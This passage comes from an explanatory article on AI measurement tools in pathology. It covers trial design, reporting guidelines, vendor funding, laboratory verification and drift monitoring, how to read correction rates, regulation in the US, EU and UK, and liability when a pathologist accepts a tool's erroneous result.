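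A large randomised trial may add better evidence on accuracy. Nanfang Hospital plans to enrol 60 pathologists and 2,000 patients with many diseases in *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis* (NCT07408167). Pathologists will diagnose cases with and without an AI model in a randomised crossover. The hospital aims to show that the model makes junior pathologists better and senior ones no worse. It has also registered a similar trial in stomach cancer, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*.

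According to the registry details published by Syfrah (2026), the trial involves hospitals in Guangzhou, Chongqing and Zhengzhou, and outcome assessors will not know which diagnoses were assisted. Recruitment had not begun when the hospital last updated the record in February 2026. The trial was planned to start in March 2026, with the main results due at the end of 2028 and completion a year later. The models of 2026 will be old by then, so laboratories may learn more from the trial about how pathologists use such tools than about which tool to buy.

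The main outcome is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC can improve even if decisions do not. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, AI modestly improved the AUC and shortened reading time, but accuracy did not change significantly. Recording both a suspicion score and a decision about whether to recall the patient made this difference visible.

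The Chinese trial's other registered outcomes are diagnostic time and confidence. The record doesn't specify a reference standard, a washout period or the non-inferiority margin for senior pathologists. It also lists no outcome for cases where the model is wrong, for further tests or for treatment. The full protocol may cover these, but as registered the trial mainly addresses level 2 of the scale.

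### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines help readers of a study to spot such gaps. The 2015 version of STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, has 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, they include the reference standard, the cut-offs, the handling of missing data and whether the people reading the test were masked. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to AI. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and the guideline added or modified 18 items, including some on the datasets, the evaluation of the AI, and bias between groups of patients.

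One item in the STARD-AI checklist covers the tool's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Reporting this should make clear whether the tool is meant for second reading or for review and accept. But STARD-AI is a reporting guideline, so a study can follow every item and still test the tool without any readers. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, notes that the checklist is long, may become outdated quickly and depends on journals and researchers adopting it.

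### Who pays for the study

Vendors fund or help write many of these studies, often because only they have both the tool and a reason to pay. Qritive employs several of the prostate study's authors, and PathAI employees helped write the main AIM-NASH paper. The Dutch Cancer Society funded the fallopian-tube study, but one author is a shareholder and chief scientific officer of another pathology AI company.

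A study's funding alone doesn't show whether its result is wrong. The charity-funded study reported a larger time saving than the study of Primaa's commercial skin tool, and the Qritive paper reports that its tool tends to overgrade. The greater risk is in the choices made before the data are collected. A vendor can report everything accurately and still favour its tool by selecting clear slides, comparing the tool with weak readers, choosing a generous margin or leaving out the cases in which the tool misleads people.

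Registering the outcomes in advance, giving the analysis to an independent group and sharing the data all limit these choices. The Chinese trial's outcomes are registered, but there is no plan to share data on individual participants. PathAI had already discussed its margin with European regulators, so it could not pick a convenient one afterwards. The design still had other limitations, such as the rule that stopped AIM-NASH reviewers from changing a score by one point.

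## Oversight by laboratories and regulators

Even a well-designed study tests a tool only on its own slides and with its own readers. A laboratory that buys the tool may have a different stain, a different scanner and busier staff. ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, a position statement from an American laboratory-medicine society, argues that the safety of AI tools depends on how people implement and oversee them as well as how developers build them. Regulators decide what a company may sell and for what purpose, but only the laboratory can find out whether the tool works on its own samples.

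### Before the first patient

The laboratory should first write down what the tool will measure, in which samples and in which workflow. For Ki-67, a usable definition might be the percentage of stained tumour nuclei in invasive breast cancer, with a cut-off of 20%, in a review-and-accept workflow, because the marker's name alone is too vague. The definition should also list excluded samples, such as crushed biopsies, slides with marker ink and tissue types missing from the tool's training data. Someone has to apply that list, because the tool may not reject such samples itself.

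Staff then verify the tool on slides from their own laboratory, using every scanner that will supply its images. They compare its results with careful hand counts by readers who haven't seen the tool's results. The slides should include weak and strong staining and many samples near the cut-off, where small errors matter most.

Testing more slides lets the laboratory find smaller errors. Suppose the differences between the tool and the hand counts have a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 slides, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±2.2 points. With 60 slides, it is ±1.3. In the earlier example, the tool read 20.7% instead of 18% because it missed pale nuclei. That error would be clear with 60 slides, but the laboratory might miss it with 20.

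The laboratory should set its acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. For example, it might accept the tool only if the whole confidence interval for the average difference lies within three points of zero. A tool that reads 2.7 points high on 60 slides would then fail, because its interval runs from 1.4 to 4.0, while a tool that reads one point high with an equally wide interval would pass. A second limit should cover the share of samples that the tool puts on the wrong side of the cut-off, since large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a small average difference.

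Readers can also train on the slides from verification on which the tool did worst, and then show that they can find errors in a fresh set before they review patients' results. The laboratory should record how often they find the errors, as a baseline for later checks.

### Checks while the tool is in use

Control samples reveal drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in the tool's results that has nothing to do with the patients. A laboratory can find the cause faster if it repeats the measurement from different starting points:

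| What staff measure again | Possible causes if the result shifts |
|---|---|
| The same stored image file | Software |
| The same glass slide, after a new scan | Software, scanner or fading of the slide |
| A new section from the same block of tissue, after staining and scanning | Any of these, or the stain, the section's thickness or a real difference deeper in the tissue |

If the stored file still gives 18% but a new scan of the slide gives 21%, the software probably did not cause the difference. Small shifts are normal, so staff need limits for these checks too. If 20 early scans of a control slide average 18.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a result outside 15.6% to 20.4% is more than three standard deviations from the average and would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

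For each patient, the laboratory should keep the tool's original result as well as the final one, along with the reader's name, the software version, the scanner and the stain batch. If the system overwrites the original result when a reader corrects it, nobody can later tell how the tool performed. The laboratory should also track whether corrections go up or down, because if the tool starts to read high, readers will probably make more downward corrections, even if the total number stays the same.

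In periodic blind re-reads, a second reader checks the results by measuring a random sample of finished cases by hand, without seeing the tool's result or the reported one. There is a precedent in cervical screening, where US rules require laboratories to rescreen at least a tenth of the cases that screeners call negative, although the second reader need not be blind to the first result.

External proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories, can expose an error that has been present in a laboratory's own controls from the start. It works only if staff handle the samples as they would a patient's, with the usual tool and reviewer. If the samples are digital images, the test doesn't check the laboratory's stain or scanner. Laboratories that use the same tool may also agree because they share its errors. An organiser can reduce that problem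 by comparing the results with an independent reference standard as well as with the participants' average.

Laboratories need to check the system again after any change of stain, scanner or software version, before routine use resumes. For a software update, staff can run the old and new versions on the stored verification images and count how many patients would change category. Checking a new scanner requires the glass slides, and checking a new stain requires fresh sections, so both take longer. Staff also have to update the written procedure. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2026) lists changing a process without updating its procedure among common inspection failures.

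The laboratory also needs a plan for server failures. If it makes 200 measurements a day, they take just under four hours with the tool, at the 70 seconds each in the earlier example, and nearly seven hours by hand, at 120 seconds each. The plan must therefore say which patients come first and who does the extra work. It should also require the report to state how the reader made the measurement. Automatic ejection fractions were lower than hand-traced ones in the Norwegian ultrasound study, so a patient measured by hand during an outage could seem to have improved.

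### What a falling correction rate means

Many laboratories will have one figure to hand without any extra work, the share of the tool's results that readers correct. It depends on the readers as well as on the tool:

correction rate = (1 − a) × c + a × s

As before, a is the tool's accuracy, c the share of its errors that readers correct and s the share of correct results that they wrongly change. A laboratory observes only the total share of results that readers change. A fall in that share can mean that the tool makes fewer errors, that readers catch fewer of them, or that readers have stopped changing correct results.

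Suppose a laboratory reviews 1,000 results in its first quarter and corrects 120. A year later it corrects 60 in 1,000. For simplicity, assume readers never change a correct result to a wrong one.

| | First quarter | A year later, if the tool improved | A year later, if checking became careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that readers correct | 120 | 60 | 60 |
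| Correction rate | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong results in the final reports | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 50 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Disagreements in 200 blind re-reads | 25 | 18 | 37 |

The correction rate is the same in the last two columns, but patients receive more than three times as many wrong results in one as in the other. A laboratory can distinguish the two cases by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. If readers still correct 30 of 50 planted errors, their checking has not changed and the tool has probably improved.

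The blind re-reads also support this conclusion. The figures assume that the second reader disagrees with every wrong result and, through ordinary observer variation, with 5% of the correct ones. Because some disagreement is unavoidable, the laboratory should compare the number of disagreements with that from its own first quarter, not with zero. At two minutes each, 200 re-reads take nearly seven hours, which most departments can manage once a quarter.

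Real changes will often be smaller than the one in this example. If readers went from catching 60% of errors to catching 50%, a set of 50 planted errors would probably not reveal the decline. A laboratory would have to combine results from several quarters, or accept that it can detect only a large decline.

A rising correction rate can also have several causes. The stain may have faded, the hospital may have started to send harder cases, or a new reader may be changing results that were correct. Comparing readers helps to identify the cause if the laboratory assigns cases at random. If one reader corrects 4% of 500 results and a colleague corrects 18% of another 500, the readers almost certainly account for the difference, but the laboratory can't tell from these figures which of them is right.

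### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software sold for measuring patients' samples as a medical device. When it authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, it created a category for software that assists pathologists with whole-slide images. An authorisation covers a stated purpose and usually particular scanners. A company whose software is cleared to assist pathologists can't market it as a replacement for them.

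Companies normally need a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or performance. A predetermined change control plan lets them make some of these changes without applying again. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA must authorise it first. Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports such a plan for a slide-viewing platform cleared that August. Proscia can add other FDA-cleared scanners, image formats and displays after validating them. The platform displays slides and doesn't measure them, but makers of measurement tools can also use these plans. A tool may then change more often than its clearance does, so laboratory staff need to know when each update arrives.

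A laboratory's duties come mainly from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the federal law on testing human samples. A laboratory that uses a cleared test unchanged must show that it can match the manufacturer's stated accuracy and precision. If it modifies the test, for example by using a scanner the clearance doesn't cover, it must establish the performance itself, which is considerably more work. For tests with no compulsory proficiency scheme, such as Ki-67, it must verify accuracy at least twice a year. CLIA doesn't cover heart ultrasound because it examines the patient, not a sample, so an ultrasound laboratory has to build similar checks into its own quality programme.

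CLIA also affects where people work. In September 2025 the federal agency that runs the scheme announced that in March 2026 it would stop waiving a requirement for remote review of digital cytology images. Laboratories that wanted to continue remote review would need a separate certificate for each remote location.

Many American laboratories meet CLIA through accreditation by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors work from checklists. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, describes a new requirement, released in December 2025, for laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks in advance. CAP intends them to begin this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow, and a measurement tool usually involves all three. The same edition of the checklists expanded the provisions on digital pathology, according to CAP. The checklist for all laboratories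 covers proficiency testing, quality management and equipment checks (CAP, 2024). These requirements are general, so each laboratory still has to decide how many slides to test and how much error to accept.

Some laboratories build their own tools. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, under its device regulations. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the FDA had exceeded its authority and that the agency did not appeal. AABB, which represents blood banks and transfusion services, had joined a coalition against the rule. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the earlier wording in September 2025.

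CLP (2025), a trade magazine, describes the result as a return to "enforcement discretion", the FDA's long-standing practice of generally not regulating such tests. That term implies that the agency could regulate them if it chose, which is hard to reconcile with the court's finding. In practice, a laboratory that develops its own Ki-67 counter is overseen mainly under CLIA and by its accreditor, and no federal reviewer examines the evidence before the laboratory uses the counter on patients' samples. A company that sells the same kind of software to many laboratories is not exempt from FDA regulation.

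### European Union

The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers software that measures samples taken from the body. Heart ultrasound tools come under the parallel regulation for medical devices. Under the IVDR, a company must show that the measurement is medically meaningful and that the tool makes it accurately and performs well in the intended patients. Tools used to diagnose or stage cancer are generally in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess them.

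Many products on the market have not yet been through this process. The older directive let companies certify most laboratory software themselves, and products that qualified under it can stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on risk class, as Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The deadline for class C is the end of 2028. A European laboratory buying a tool today should ask which law it was certified under, because the CE mark looks the same under both.

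A European hospital may also build a tool for its own use without review by a notified body. It must have a suitable quality system, document the tool's design and performance, and not supply the tool to other organisations. European hospitals therefore face more written conditions than American laboratories do for software they develop themselves.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. A measurement tool counts as high-risk if it falls under a listed product law such as the IVDR and that law requires outside assessment. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the results correctly, and disregard or override them. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,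 authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply to laboratory tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, delayed them by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices and diagnostics. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must comply earlier, from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Tools already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, so some laboratories could be using tools not covered by Article 14 well after 2028.

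One reason for the delay was the lack of agreed technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show compliance. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A company designing its review screen today has no harmonised standard for adequate human oversight.

Article 14 may never apply to these tools directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking high-risk AI in medical devices and diagnostics out of the AI Act's direct requirements and adding AI rules to the device laws through later legislation. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept this proposal when it voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. The full Parliament has yet to vote, and negotiations with national governments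 would follow.

The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from independent checks, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could put patients at risk. Trevino, who is more sympathetic to the reform, says its diagnostics provisions remove outside checkpoints but leave the underlying obligations in place. A weakness that a reviewer would once have caught early may surface only after the product is in use. That would make a laboratory's own verification more important.

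### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software sold for a medical purpose as a medical device. Great Britain has its own regulations, dating from 2002, but also accepts products with the European CE mark. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Since June 2025, companies selling devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect safety data after sale and report serious incidents.

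The MHRA's stated principles go further than its binding rules. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the person and the AI together. Regulators in all three countries have therefore accepted in principle that a tool's accuracy alone is not enough. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Its recommendations are due in 2026.

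The Royal College of Pathologists, the profession's standard-setting body, supports AI as an aid to pathologists, not a substitute for them. Its guidance influences practice, but the College does not license software or inspect laboratories. Accreditors inspect laboratories against the international standard ISO 15189, which requires them to verify a method before using it. In England, an NHS organisation that introduces clinical software must also keep a record of its hazards and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee its safety. The hazard record is an obvious place for a laboratory to list a tool's known failures and the checks meant to catch them.

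### AIM-NASH: a narrow permission

Regulators can define an assisted workflow tightly. The 2025 European and American decisions on AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, cover only drug trials, so neither permits a hospital to use the tool to diagnose or treat patients. The European Medicines Agency states that its opinion does not affect any requirements under the device regulations or the AI Act.

One pathologist confirms that the sample is usable, looks for other findings, and accepts or rejects each of the four scores. According to the FDA, the pathologist reviews both the whole-slide image and the tool's output before deciding. The European terms limit the tool to one scanner model and to its current "locked" version, which no longer learns from new data.

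Locking makes the evidence easier to interpret, since the version in use is the one that PathAI tested. Major changes, however, such as adding a large amount of new training data, might require a new qualification. The European agency has no procedure for amending an existing qualification, so even minor changes must be documented in the application for each drug whose trials used the tool. An American change control plan lets a device maker prepare for new scanners, but AIM-NASH has no equivalent in Europe. A trial can last for years, so a drug company would be wise to keep one version throughout, or to rescore all its stored images if the version changes.

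PathAI plans to track one-point disagreements between pathologists and the tool as well as rejections, which require a two-point difference and send the score for a second opinion. Two-point differences are so rare that the rejection rate can hardly fall, so it would give little warning if pathologists stopped checking carefully. One-point disagreements are much more common, and a sharp drop in them could be an early sign of careless review.

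The plan also compares scores with an expert consensus, which can show whether the tool itself has drifted. PathAI will collect extra biopsies with little or no scarring or inflammation, because the training set contained few of them. The European agency noted that all the validation data came from the United States and recommended that any further studies include pathologists from other regions. These measures are close to what a hospital laboratory would need, but PathAI can spread the cost over many large trials.

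### Who answers for an error

Suppose a patient has unnecessary chemotherapy because a tool reported a Ki-67 index of 20.7% instead of 18% and a pathologist accepted the result. The tool missed pale nuclei, the laboratory never tested the tool on slides prepared with its own stain, and the pathologist did not recount. Legal liability will depend on the country and the facts, but the developer, the laboratory and the pathologist each had a different opportunity to prevent the error.

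The company chose the training data and wrote the instructions. It is most clearly at fault if it knew that the tool missed pale nuclei and didn't warn its customers. A European directive will make claims against software companies easier. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product, so an injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent.

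The laboratory could have found the error by doing careful counts on 60 slides. Under CLIA, its director is responsible for the quality of testing and for employing enough competent staff. A director would also be responsible if the laboratory used the tool on an excluded sample or installed an update without checking it.

The pathologist signed the report and is the easiest person to blame, but was probably the least able to detect this error, because a shift of under three points is invisible without a recount. It would be reasonable to hold the pathologist responsible for accepting a result from a visibly faded slide or ignoring a large area of unmarked tumour. Blaming them for a small, consistent software error would only shift responsibility to the last person in the process. The statement that pathologists are "fully responsible" for interpreting AIM-NASH establishes who must make the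 decision, but pathologists still can't use information that isn't on the screen.

Staffing can also leave too little time for the required review. In the earlier example, a careful review took 70 seconds on average, including the wait and any corrections. If a manager allows two hours for 200 measurements, the reader has 36 seconds for each, which is less than the 40 seconds needed for checking alone. A reader who keeps to the schedule must skip some checks, even if the written procedure requires them.

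US cervical screening has a partial safeguard against this. CLIA limits the number of slides a screener may read in a day and forbids laboratories from using the limit as a target. CLIA has no comparable limit for pathologists who check a tool's counts. The EU AI Act's requirement to give overseers the necessary support could be read to include enough time, but nobody can rely on that yet because the duty does not apply now and may never apply.

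A laboratory can check whether its staffing is adequate without waiting for a legal limit. It can time careful reviews during verification, base the rota on those times, and later compare them with how long readers keep each case open. If readers are far quicker than they were during verification and also miss more planted errors, the laboratory should reduce the workload or return to measuring by hand until it has fixed the problem. Readers also need to be able to reject a result without falling behind and having to explain the delay.

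Some laboratories may decide that full review isn't worth the time, and for an accurate tool they could be right, since reviewers sometimes introduce more errors than they correct. The workflow is then close to full automation, and the laboratory should verify it as such by testing the tool's unreviewed results against a reference standard. It should also check that the tool's clearance allows this use, and tell the doctors who receive the reports that nobody has checked the measurement.
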